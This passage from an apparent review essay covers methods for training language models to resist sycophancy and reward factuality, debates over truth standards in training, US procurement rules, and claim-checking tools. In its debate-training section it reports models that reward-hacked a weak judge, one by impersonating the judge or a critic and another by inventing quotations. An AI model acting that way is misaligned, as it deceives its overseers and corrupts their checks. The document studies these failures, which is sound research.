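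The reply works well for errors that the model has some reason to doubt, but much less well for confident misconceptions, which an honest model will repeat and the Bayesian Truth Serum can reinforce. It also depends on confidence staying reliable outside the training questions, and the calibration error of 0.21 in Damani and colleagues' experiment shows that this is far from assured. For high-stakes advice, a reward for honesty therefore needs to be combined with outside evidence, especially where the model is confident.

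## Rewarding models for correcting users and testing their own answers

A model can represent the claim that antibiotics cure flu as false and still write the message the user wants. The fourth position is therefore that training should reward models for examining the premise of a request, objecting with reasons when the premise is wrong, and keeping a sound answer when the user pushes back. Training should also reward them for applying the same scrutiny to their own drafts.

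*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives evidence that a model can detect a false statement and still agree with it. Pandey studied attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, in twelve open-weight models. In each model, many of the heads that responded most to an isolated false statement also responded most when a user asserted a falsehood. Disabling these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with users' errors from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements only went from 69% to 70%. Teaching such a model more facts would probably do little to reduce its sycophancy. The result is less clear for the largest models, which seem to spread the same work over more components. At 70 billion parameters, disabling the shared heads was not enough to change behaviour.

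### When disagreement is warranted

A reward for disagreement needs a rule for when to disagree. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose one by treating sycophancy as a boundary failure, in which support for the user begins to damage the reasoning in the reply. They call a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user expresses or implies a belief, preference or self-image.
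2. The reply moves towards it, for example by endorsing it, building on its premise or leaving out a correction.
3. The move makes the reply worse in some specific way, such as dropping a needed caveat or overstating certainty.

Comforting someone or changing an answer in response to new evidence can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. A reply can also meet all three without making a claim that a fact-checker could reject. In one example, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and says a paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply acknowledges the introduction's strengths and suggests checking whether it anticipates reviewers' concerns. The other says the advisor is probably too cautious and advises against spending much time on revisions. Only the second is sycophantic under this rule, because it replaces a reasonable doubt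 with unsupported confidence.

Li and colleagues want developers to give user satisfaction less weight when it conflicts with a needed correction, and to reward truthful disagreement when it is warranted. They did not train a model this way, but they tested whether people could apply the rule by having three annotators label 48 items. The annotators' agreement was 0.67 on whether a reply was sycophantic and 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward built on such labels would include much of this disagreement.

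### The argument for confrontation

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) take this position furthest in *Antagonistic AI*. They argue that preference tuning depends on how a reply feels when it is rated, so it may favour the least uncomfortable reply over the one that does the most good in the long run. They propose exploring systems that are critical, confrontational, interrupting or even rude, for people who choose to use them.

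Cai and colleagues draw part of their case from clinical practice. In acceptance and commitment therapy and dialectical behaviour therapy, people learn to face discomfort instead of avoiding it. They also compare a harsh exchange with a machine to exposure therapy, in which patients confront what they fear under controlled conditions. If these therapies are a good guide, a companion that only soothes may help someone avoid a problem, and real support sometimes has to include confrontation. But patients agree to such treatment and keep some control over it. Cai and colleagues suspect the benefit depends on that control, so they want users to opt in. They also want the system to check whether the moment is suitable, and to make the antagonism part of a role or a stated purpose.

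The evidence is limited. The researchers prompted existing models to be antagonistic and tried them on themselves, then ran a workshop in which 17 people designed fictional systems. One researcher still uses a prompt that makes the model harshly criticise every idea, and finds it helpful for brainstorming. Another described a personal difficulty and received a flippant reply about having better things to do, which led the researcher to put the phone down and do them. Standard GPT-4 offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept the researcher's attention for longer but relieved no distress. However, Llama-2 told one of the researchers that "quitting smoking is a stupid idea".

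That reply shows the main weakness of rewarding antagonism for its own sake. A model that opposes everything considers the facts no more than one that agrees with everything. Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, found the idea intriguing but noted that it had not yet been tested empirically. They also warned that overly critical feedback can lead people to disregard correct and relevant information. The training methods that researchers have tested reward opposition only when the user, or the model's own draft, is wrong.

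### Balanced pairs

The simplest of these methods uses DPO. Pandey took questions from TriviaQA and wrote two prompts for each, in which a user states an answer and asks whether it is correct. The chosen reply agrees if the user is right, and otherwise disagrees and gives the correct answer. The rejected reply agrees with wrong answers and disagrees with right ones. Without the prompts where the user is right, a model could fit every pair by always disagreeing.

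Training on 1,000 pairs took less than an hour on one GPU. Afterward, Mistral-7B agreed with wrong users 2% of the time, down from 28%, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B did so 28% of the time, down from 52%. These are large effects for so little training, but the evaluation used only 50 new questions, in the same single-turn format as the training data.

Pandey also checked whether training had changed the models' internal signal that a statement is false. A probe trained to detect from a model's activations when a user was wrong could pick out isolated false statements about as well as before. A sham version of the training, which randomly swapped chosen and rejected replies, also left the probe's performance almost unchanged. The real training therefore seems to have changed how the models used the signal rather than the signal itself. This fits the idea that disagreement is a separate skill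 from knowledge, but it also suggests a weakness. Pandey warns that prompts that restore the old route to agreement might bring the sycophancy back.

### Rewarding the steps that settle a question

Balanced pairs teach a model which reply to give but not how to work out whether the user is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents SMART, a two-stage method that trains the reasoning that comes before the reply.

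The first stage collects examples of reasoning with a tree search. At the start of each new step, the search looks at the model's probabilities for the next token and follows the smallest set of tokens that together have more than a 90% chance. It therefore tries many continuations where the model is unsure and few where it is confident. Each step then receives a progress reward:

progress = H(before the step) − H(after the step)

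H is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers and is 0 when the model is certain. Suppose a model is evenly split on whether antibiotics cure flu, so its entropy is 1 bit. Recalling that a virus causes flu makes it 90% confident that they don't, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, so the reward for that step is the difference, 0.53. A step that only repeats the question leaves the entropy unchanged, so its reward is 0.

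In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the model on these examples. The total reward is the sum of the progress rewards, plus 1 point if the final answer is right. The extra point is essential because entropy also falls when a step makes the model more confident in the user's mistaken claim, so the progress rewards alone could reward the model for reasoning toward agreement with the user.

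Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on Anthropic's 2023 sycophancy questions. The table gives the three models' average accuracy, in percent. In one test the user challenges a correct answer, and in the other the user's question contains an error.

| Method | User challenges a correct answer | User's question contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure from the user | 55.1 | 51.3 |
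| Pressure, no training | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| Prompt to think step by step | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| GRPO | 37.5 | 32.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on SMART's examples | 36.4 | 28.0 |
| SMART | 53.8 | 47.1 |

SMART recovered nearly all the accuracy that the models had lost under pressure. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples recovered much less, so the rewards contributed to the recovery as well as the reasoning in the examples. The search also contributed, since the same reinforcement learning did less well with examples from best-of-N sampling (42.9% and 32.0%).

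The skill carried over only partly to new situations. Llama-2 trained with SMART was 51.6% accurate against the standard challenge, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", but 38.9% accurate against a reworded challenge with much the same meaning. That was still more than twice GRPO's 16.7%, but a model that had fully learned to weigh objections should not lose so much accuracy when the wording changes.

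### Arguing against its own answer

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) have the model supply the objections itself. They first measured how two models responded to challenges. When the model was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer only 53% of the time, and Gemma-2 9B only 25%. Further training for accuracy improved the models' first answers but not their ability to defend them.

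In their method, which they call Self-Disagreement, one model goes through three turns for each training question:

1. It answers the question.
2. In a separate context, it argues against that answer as strongly as it can, without knowing whether the answer is right.
3. It returns to its original role, rules on whether the objection's answer is correct, and then gives a final answer.

Leaving out small penalties for formatting, the reward is

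R = w · S + T + 0.4 · V − 0.5 · G − 0.5 · F

S is 1 if the final answer is correct, T is 1 if the first answer is correct, and V is 1 if the ruling is correct. G is 1 if the model gave up a correct answer, and F is 1 if it rejected a correct objection and stayed wrong. All five are otherwise 0. The weight w is normally 1 but rises to 2 when the first answer and the objection are both wrong, because the model then has to find the correct answer itself.

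The model earns 2.4 points for keeping a right answer against a wrong objection and 0.5 for accepting the objection. When its answer is wrong and the objection is right, it earns 1.4 points for accepting the objection and −0.5 for rejecting it. The correct choice earns 1.9 points more in both cases, so the reward favours neither holding firm nor giving in. The objection itself earns nothing, so the model has no incentive to learn to argue weakly against itself.

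Abbasloo and Cheng compared this with other kinds of reinforcement learning on the same questions. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct after a challenge, averaged over nine public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. In the last two columns, every model received the same first answer and the same objection, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Training | Qwen, own objections | Gemma, own objections | Qwen, fixed objections | Gemma, fixed objections |
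|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 19.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 |
| Accuracy of one answer | 50.1 | 23.1 | 51.4 | 52.0 |
| Second attempt, no objection | 50.8 | 28.5 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Judging its own answer | 52.4 | 29.3 | 52.2 | 54.0 |
| SCoRe, an earlier self-correction method | 53.2 | 31.5 | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.9 | 37.8 | 66.4 | 64.3 |

The test with fixed objections is the better one because it holds the first answers and the objections constant, so only the decision can differ. When models argue with themselves, a higher score can also come from better first answers or weaker objections. With fixed objections, Self-Disagreement gained 11 to 14 points, while no other method gained much more than one. In a separate test with 17 challengers, the trained models kept about 89% of their right answers against wrong challenges, but they also accepted fewer correct challenges.

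The content of the objections mattered. Qwen3-8B gained 2.7 points on the benchmarks when it trained against objections unrelated to its answer, compared with 5.9 points with the full method. Using a larger model, Qwen3-14B, to write the objections gave a gain of 5.1 points, so a stronger model brought no extra benefit. The method therefore takes less compute than one that needs a second model throughout training.

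### Reflection that changes the answer

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait, let me check" before they finish. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, call this superficial reflection when it leads to no real improvement. Prompting models to reflect more does not always help. When Beigi and colleagues prompted their models to review an answer that the user had challenged, average accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 14.6% without the prompt.

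Wang, Song and colleagues train a model to reflect better on its own answers in two stages. In the first, which they call self-critique fine-tuning, the model solves mathematics problems and critiques each solution. The researchers then fine-tune it on only the critiques that reach the correct answer, including some that confirm a right solution and some that correct a wrong one. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards both a correct final answer and the quality of the reflection. GPT-4o scores that quality from 0 to 10, based on whether the reflection is truthful, specific and thorough and suggests how to proceed. Reflection that faults a correct step or approves a wrong one scores at most 2.

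The researchers applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after fine-tuning and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, without critiques, raised it only to 59.1%. With a smaller model, accuracy on a competition mathematics test peaked near 49% under the combined reward and levelled off between 42% and 44% under either reward alone.

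Neither these gains nor the researchers' main measure of reflection shows that reflection caused the improvement. That measure, the Effective Reflection Ratio, is the share of reflection phrases that appear in correct answers, so it can rise just because more answers are correct, even if the phrases have no effect.

A stronger test compares answers before and after a critique. Another model first attempted the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition and got 23.3% of them right. The Qwen model then criticised each solution and gave a final answer.

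| Critic | Right after critique | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| After self-critique fine-tuning | 33.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 30.0 | 3.3 |

Before training, the critic corrected one wrong answer and made two correct answers wrong. After both stages of training, it corrected nine and made one wrong. Some of the corrections may have come from solving the problem afresh instead of finding the error. The fully trained model averaged 63.1% on the same competition when it worked alone, so it would probably have done better by ignoring the other model's solutions. Wrong drafts may still have led it to wrong answers.

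Abbasloo and Cheng checked whether concessions were similarly empty. They collected 121 cases in which an untrained model had given up a right answer, and had three leading models read the reasoning without knowing its source. The three judged every concession empty because the conceding model had adopted the challenger's answer without any valid pushback or had merely restated it. When training included the exchange but rewarded only the first answer, the final answer matched the challenger's about 69% of the time. Also rewarding a correct ruling reduced this to about 40%. The three models did not examine why trained models kept their answers, so a trained model could still keep a right answer for a poor reason.

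### Debate before a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash to play two roles. The generator solves a mathematics problem, and the critic argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge. It reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. If six of the eight votes support the solution, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

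The comparison generator, trained on the same judge's votes but without a critic, soon learned to win votes with wrong answers. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The generator trained with a critic did not learn this trick, and its accuracy stayed close to its peak.

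Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, which also prevents it from fully explaining a subtle error. It often found real gaps in the reasoning but quibbled over the wording of problems. Late in training it rarely conceded, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Its reward had trained it to argue one side, much like the antagonist that Cai and colleagues describe. The generator is the better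 candidate for an assistant because it learned to write solutions that could withstand the critic's objections.

An opponent's criticism helps only if the judge can assess it. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic won votes by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply to the critique restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the normal judge. In another experiment, they used known answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned this slowly, but it learned to recognise right and wrong solutions well enough when that was the task, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge.

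### What this means for open-ended advice

Debate is the only one of these methods that can train a model without known answers, as the Bayesian Truth Serum reward does. Training on balanced pairs requires known answers to determine which reply is better, and SMART needs them to score the end of each line of reasoning. Self-Disagreement uses them to check both answers and the ruling, and self-critique training uses them to filter critiques and reward final answers.

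Many requests for advice contain a checkable premise. The claim that antibiotics cure flu is known to be false, so a developer could use it in any of these methods, even though the message to the doctor has no single correct wording. A model that learns to examine such premises might also examine others that nobody has checked. The evidence for this is weak so far, because the training and tests used mostly trivia, mathematics and other questions with definite answers, and SMART lost accuracy even when the challenge was only reworded.

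Good disagreement is harder to reward on questions with no known answer, such as whether to leave a job or whether an introduction is ready to submit. Debate could in principle cover such questions, but Kenton and colleagues caution that a judge may find it much harder there to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. A developer could also turn Li and colleagues' example of the two replies about the introduction into a DPO pair, with the more careful reply as the chosen response, and collect thousands of similar pairs. Annotators would then decide which disagreements are warranted.

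## The case against building one standard of truth into training

The methods described so far use annotators, answer keys and collections of web pages to help decide which replies count as correct. The fifth position is that no developer should build a single standard of correctness into a model that millions of people use. Its defenders accept that antibiotics don't work against flu, but they argue that much of what people ask is less clear-cut. They also argue that labels meant to mark truth can carry a political slant, and that rewarding text that looks accurate doesn't produce a system that cares whether it is right.

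### Whoever chooses the sources chooses the verdicts

A factuality reward depends on which documents the developers choose, and Binary RAR finds its documents by searching with a reference answer. This is harmless for a date of birth, but on a disputed question, searching with one side's answer will tend to find pages that agree with it. The reward will then penalise answers that take the other side for contradicting those pages.

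Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, object that developers have reduced truth to accuracy against a "ground truth" in their data. They argue that removing every error before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, and that even compiling one would mean adopting a rigid view of truth. They also argue that fine-tuning and human feedback favour simple, easily verified facts over questions with several defensible answers. The training sets described earlier are consistent with that criticism, since they consist mostly of trivia, biographies and mathematics.

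Knowledge also changes. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Researchers then found that a bacterium causes many of them, and that antibiotics cure those cases. A reward based on the textbooks of the time would have penalized a model for correctly saying that bacteria cause ulcers.

How much force these objections have depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | What a reward could do |
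|---|---|---|
| Settled | Antibiotics do not act on the flu virus. | Penalise answers that contradict it. |
| Disputed among experts | The antiviral drug oseltamivir keeps many flu patients out of hospital. | Reward an accurate account of the evidence on each side. |
| Value-laden | Hospitals should require nurses to have a flu vaccine. | Check the factual premises and leave the conclusion unscored. |
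| Predictive | Next winter's flu season will be worse than the last one. | Ask for a probability and apply the Brier score once the outcome is known. |

Developers can't wait a year to check each prediction, but they could train the model on events that happened after its pre-training data ended.

Existing checkers do not sort claims in this way. If Binary RAR's stored pages disagree about oseltamivir, an answer that takes either side contradicts some of them and may earn 0, while one that describes the disagreement may pass. That is roughly the right result. But if the stored pages all take the same side, the checker will treat the dispute as settled.

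Sorting factual claims from opinions first would help, but that also takes judgment. For example, "Doctors prescribe too many antibiotics" combines a claim about how many they prescribe with an opinion about how many is too many. People can also misuse the sorting by calling an opinion settled in order to enforce it, or by calling a false claim a matter of values to keep it from being checked.

The best reply to this argument is that developers can't avoid choosing a standard. Even ordinary preference tuning applies one, which comes from the raters. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a globally diverse group of raters has an incentive to give the ratings they think their employers want, and that those employers are mostly American or at least Western. Outsiders can read a list of sources and object to it, which is much harder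 to do with thousands of unpublished ratings. This reply is a good case for making the standard explicit, but a weaker one for applying the same standard to everyone.

### Truth labels and political slant

The worry about politics has some experimental support. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a reward model trained only to prefer true statements would also prefer one side's politics. They started from three Pythia models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each one separately on four datasets:

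- TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods
- FEVER, claims about people, places and things based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, science questions
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

The researchers first removed the explicitly political examples they could find, which made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. One pair set the benefits of investing in clean energy against the complaint that subsidies distort the market.

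In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, left-leaning statements had the higher average score. The gap usually grew with model size and also varied by topic. The regression coefficients imply that left-leaning statements scored about 0.23 points higher on labor unions and 0.07 higher on climate change, while right-leaning statements scored about 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxation.

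Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations for the slant. Political content in the training data was an unlikely cause, because the slant remained after they removed the political content they found. The other possible cause was style, since a model could learn to give lower scores to statements with negations, for instance, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more of them. To test this, they trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. Its slant resembled that of the larger models on the AI-written facts but not on the other three datasets, so style probably doesn't explain most of the effect. They left the cause open, but suggest that models may learn during pre-training which topics are politicised.

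The implications for factuality rewards are less clear than the headline result. Many of the test statements are opinions about policy, which are neither true nor false, and a model trained only on facts and falsehoods has no sound basis for scoring them. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a reward meant for facts is used to score value-laden text, which is a reason not to use it that way. The researchers also could not entirely rule out that GPT-3.5 had phrased one side's statements more persuasively. They studied only reward models, so they did not show that an assistant trained on these scores would shift to the left.

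A harder test would use pairs of well-established facts, one awkward for the left and one awkward for the right. If the reward models gave higher scores to the facts awkward for the right, they would be misjudging what is true, which is worse than favouring one side on a policy question such as unions. The checkers described earlier compare each claim with documents instead of generalising from labels, though the language models that do the comparing could still be slanted.

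Dropping the truth labels would not remove the left-leaning slant. Fulay and colleagues also tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three favoured the left-leaning statements. The study can't show which kind of training produces the larger slant.

On a politicised question of fact, such as what causes climate change, the evidence may favour one side's account. A reward that gave both accounts the same score would then be neutral but inaccurate, and no choice of labels can resolve this conflict between neutrality and accuracy.

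### Whether a rewarded model cares about the truth

A different objection would apply even if the labels were perfect. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. In a passage quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a Language Log post about the paper of the same name, he explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may say something true but misrepresents what he is up to.

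In that paper, published in 2024, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the idea to language models. They argue that a model can't be concerned with truth and that its developers designed it to produce text that looks like a sincere attempt to state facts, so its output is bullshit whether or not it is accurate. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Their argument needs only the soft kind, so it doesn't depend on ChatGPT having intentions.

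If they are right, a factuality reward changes which sentences a model tends to produce but doesn't make it care whether they are true. Binary RAR trains a model to write sentences that a checker won't find contradicted. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point when they call language models "incidental truth tellers", whose accurate answers come from probability and feedback, not from any aim to tell the truth.

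*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* (Springer Nature Communities) replies that the label misapplies Frankfurt's concept, because a language model isn't an agent and so can't be indifferent to truth in his sense. It argues that the danger lies in systems that simulate expertise without logical grounding. A more practical reply is that users need reliability, and a tool can be reliable without caring about the truth, as a thermometer is.

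But unlike a thermometer, which works the same way whether or not anyone has checked that day's reading, a language model trained on checked questions may behave differently on unchecked ones. This is the part of the objection that matters for training, and the evidence on it is mixed. The confidence levels that Damani and colleagues' model gave were much less accurate on new kinds of question than on the kind used in training. But the components that Pandey disabled in a small model had been tracking falsehood and affecting its output. That is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to the truth, though whether it counts as concern for the truth is partly a question of definition.

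Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticize the goal of making assistants "helpful, harmless and honest", a formula that Anthropic's researchers introduced and many developers say they follow. They argue that developers often confuse honesty with truthfulness, and that preference tuning is poorly suited to producing either. One of its purposes is to reduce human input, which leaves fewer chances for a person to catch a factual error. They also argue that models can't introspect. When a model writes "I'm not sure", this may be only the most likely text in that context and reflect no doubt about the answer. The point about introspection applies more to ordinary preference tuning than to confidence rewards, which can make stated confidence informative on familiar questions whether or not the model introspects.

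Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues' argument about power is harder to answer. They say that preference tuning builds into a model, at best, the values some people held at one particular time. Widespread use then spreads those values to communities that had no say in them, without forcing anyone to accept them. Much the same is true of a list of approved sources. They don't think a better training method can solve this. They want models to be designed together with the institutions and procedures, including democratic ones, that decide what the models should do.

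### When a government writes the standard

The United States has already tried to set a standard through government purchasing. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless users prompt those judgments or can readily see them.

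Most researchers who work on factuality would accept the first principle as written, and its clause on uncertainty roughly describes how a reward should treat disputed claims. The order also describes a real failure, in which a model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them.

The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of a dogma and says that this includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Psychologists disagree about how strongly unconscious bias affects people's behaviour. By listing the concept as part of a dogma, the order takes a position on a disputed claim, even though its own principles tell models to acknowledge uncertainty.

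The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued instructions in December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the neutrality principle without mentioning diversity programs. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for four things:

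- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which usually covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies can also ask what the vendor did in training that affects factuality, and how its system prompt tells the model to handle contradictory information. The guidance doesn't specify a test of truthfulness or a list of reliable sources. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) complains that nobody can tell how OMB expects a model to determine what is accurate, and that vendors evaluate themselves. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was part of a coalition that warned OMB that xAI's model Grok broke the rules, citing conspiratorial content and Holocaust denial talking points. According to Hickok, the administration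 kept expanding Grok's use. A standard this vague leaves officials free to enforce it against some vendors and overlook others.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, then had to turn the principles into contract language. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (early 2026), restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It also allowed the government to test models for truthfulness with its own benchmarks, which it would not have to disclose. A vendor could therefore fail without learning which answers the government considered correct.

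The final clause is milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA removed the ban on ideological judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" after objections from industry. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure their models to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

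The Pentagon took a firmer line a day later. Its October 20 memo says compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory and provides templates for writing both principles into contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Pentagon components can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. Two parts of the same government now ask vendors for truthfulness in different terms.

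This applies only to models the government buys, and the order says the federal government should hesitate to regulate private ones. But a developer that doesn't want to maintain a separate government version might train its main model to meet the order's requirements.

### A legal duty with plural sources

Wachter and colleagues also want public authorities to have a role, although they share many of the sceptics' doubts about ground truth. They worry about "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident output that contains small errors, misleading references or biased information. Each instance may do little damage, but they argue that many instances degrade shared knowledge over time.

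Wachter and her colleagues searched European Union law for a duty to tell the truth and found only limited ones, mostly tied to particular sectors, professions or state bodies. The most promising precedent came from Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They propose a new duty to reduce careless speech for companies that provide general-purpose language models. Developers would have to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes and draw on plural and representative sources. In a summary from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter describes the aim as "public governance of truth".

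This proposal is broader than the American order because it covers what companies offer to everyone. It is also better protected against capture, since an open process would at least give opponents a chance to object before the standard reached a model, whereas a president can name a dogma in a single document.

Still, democratic input suits some kinds of claim much better than others. A public process is a reasonable way to decide how an assistant should discuss compulsory vaccination for nurses, but a poor way to find out whether a drug works. Similarly, the demand for plural sources helps with oseltamivir, where experts disagree, but it could lead a model to present a settled question, such as whether antibiotics work against flu, as an open one.

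### Scoring less, or scoring attribution

A developer could meet many of these objections by scoring only settled claims, meaning those on which several independent reference works agree. In the ulcer case, this approach would still have rewarded the old view at first. Once the reference works began to disagree, the checker would have stopped scoring the claim, and a model would no longer have lost points for being right.

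The drawback is that everything outside the settled core is left to human preferences, including moral and personal questions, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters had a strong bias towards agreement. Requiring sources to agree also gives interest groups a reason to manufacture disagreement, since a company could remove an inconvenient finding from the reward by getting enough doubts published.

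Another option is to reward a model for attributing claims accurately. A checker may be unable to determine whether oseltamivir keeps people out of hospital, but it can compare a claim such as "this review found no clear benefit" with the review itself. Under OMB's guidance, agencies may ask about features that make a model cite its sources, and GSA's early draft would have required links and relevant excerpts whenever a system retrieved documents. Both treat citation as something a product should offer, but a developer could also reward accurate citation during training.

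Accurate attribution is not enough, because "according to this website, antibiotics cure flu" would pass if the website said so. The developer would still have to decide which sources the reward treats as worth citing. That choice does less harm here, since readers can see which sources an answer relies on and look for others. The two options also work together. An assistant trained on both could tell the user plainly that antibiotics do nothing against flu, and then name the reviews that disagree about antiviral drugs.

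## Whether factuality can be measured accurately enough to train on

Like every factuality reward, a reward for describing reviews accurately works only if a checker can judge accuracy, in this case whether the description matches the review. Training makes the checker's mistakes matter more, because the model learns to write whatever the checker accepts. Current checkers do fairly well on short, encyclopedic claims. They do worse when a claim is complex or the evidence is thin, and most do not check for omissions.

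### From a biography to a score

Suppose a model writes this biography: "Alexander Fleming was a Scottish bacteriologist born in Glasgow. In 1928 he discovered penicillin, one of the most inspiring moments in the history of science. He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1945." A typical checker scores it in four steps:

1. Splitting: a language model breaks the text into atomic claims. Here there are nine: Fleming was Scottish, was a bacteriologist, was born in Glasgow, discovered penicillin, did so in 1928, shared a Nobel Prize, won it for penicillin and received it in 1945, and the discovery was one of the most inspiring moments in science.
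2. Retrieval: a search finds relevant passages, for example in Fleming's Wikipedia article.
3. Judgment: a language model reads each claim alongside the passages and decides whether they support it. Fleming was born on a farm in Ayrshire, so the Glasgow claim fails. The claim about inspiration probably fails too, because no passage backs it.
4. Scoring: the passages support seven of the nine claims, so factual precision is 78%.

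FActScore, which Tian and colleagues used to choose their training pairs, works roughly this way. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) lists three assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a claim is not debatable, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption is doubtful even for the Fleming biography, where his birthplace counts as much as his discovery of penicillin, and in medical advice a wrong dose would count no more than a wrong date.

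The score also depends on how the checker splits the text, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. If the checker leaves out the opinion about inspiration, Fleming's biography scores seven out of eight, or 88%. If it also keeps each event together with its date and details, it may find only four claims, three of them supported, so the same single factual error lowers the score to 75%.

### Three checkers and their audits

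SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed FActScore in 2024. It splits text into claims in much the same way, but rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. It also searches Google for evidence instead of relying on one Wikipedia article.

VeriScore, the checker behind Meta's factuality reward, counts fewer claims than SAFE. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE extracted trivial statements such as "3.2 is a number" and turned one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and skips advice, fiction and opinions. Three annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

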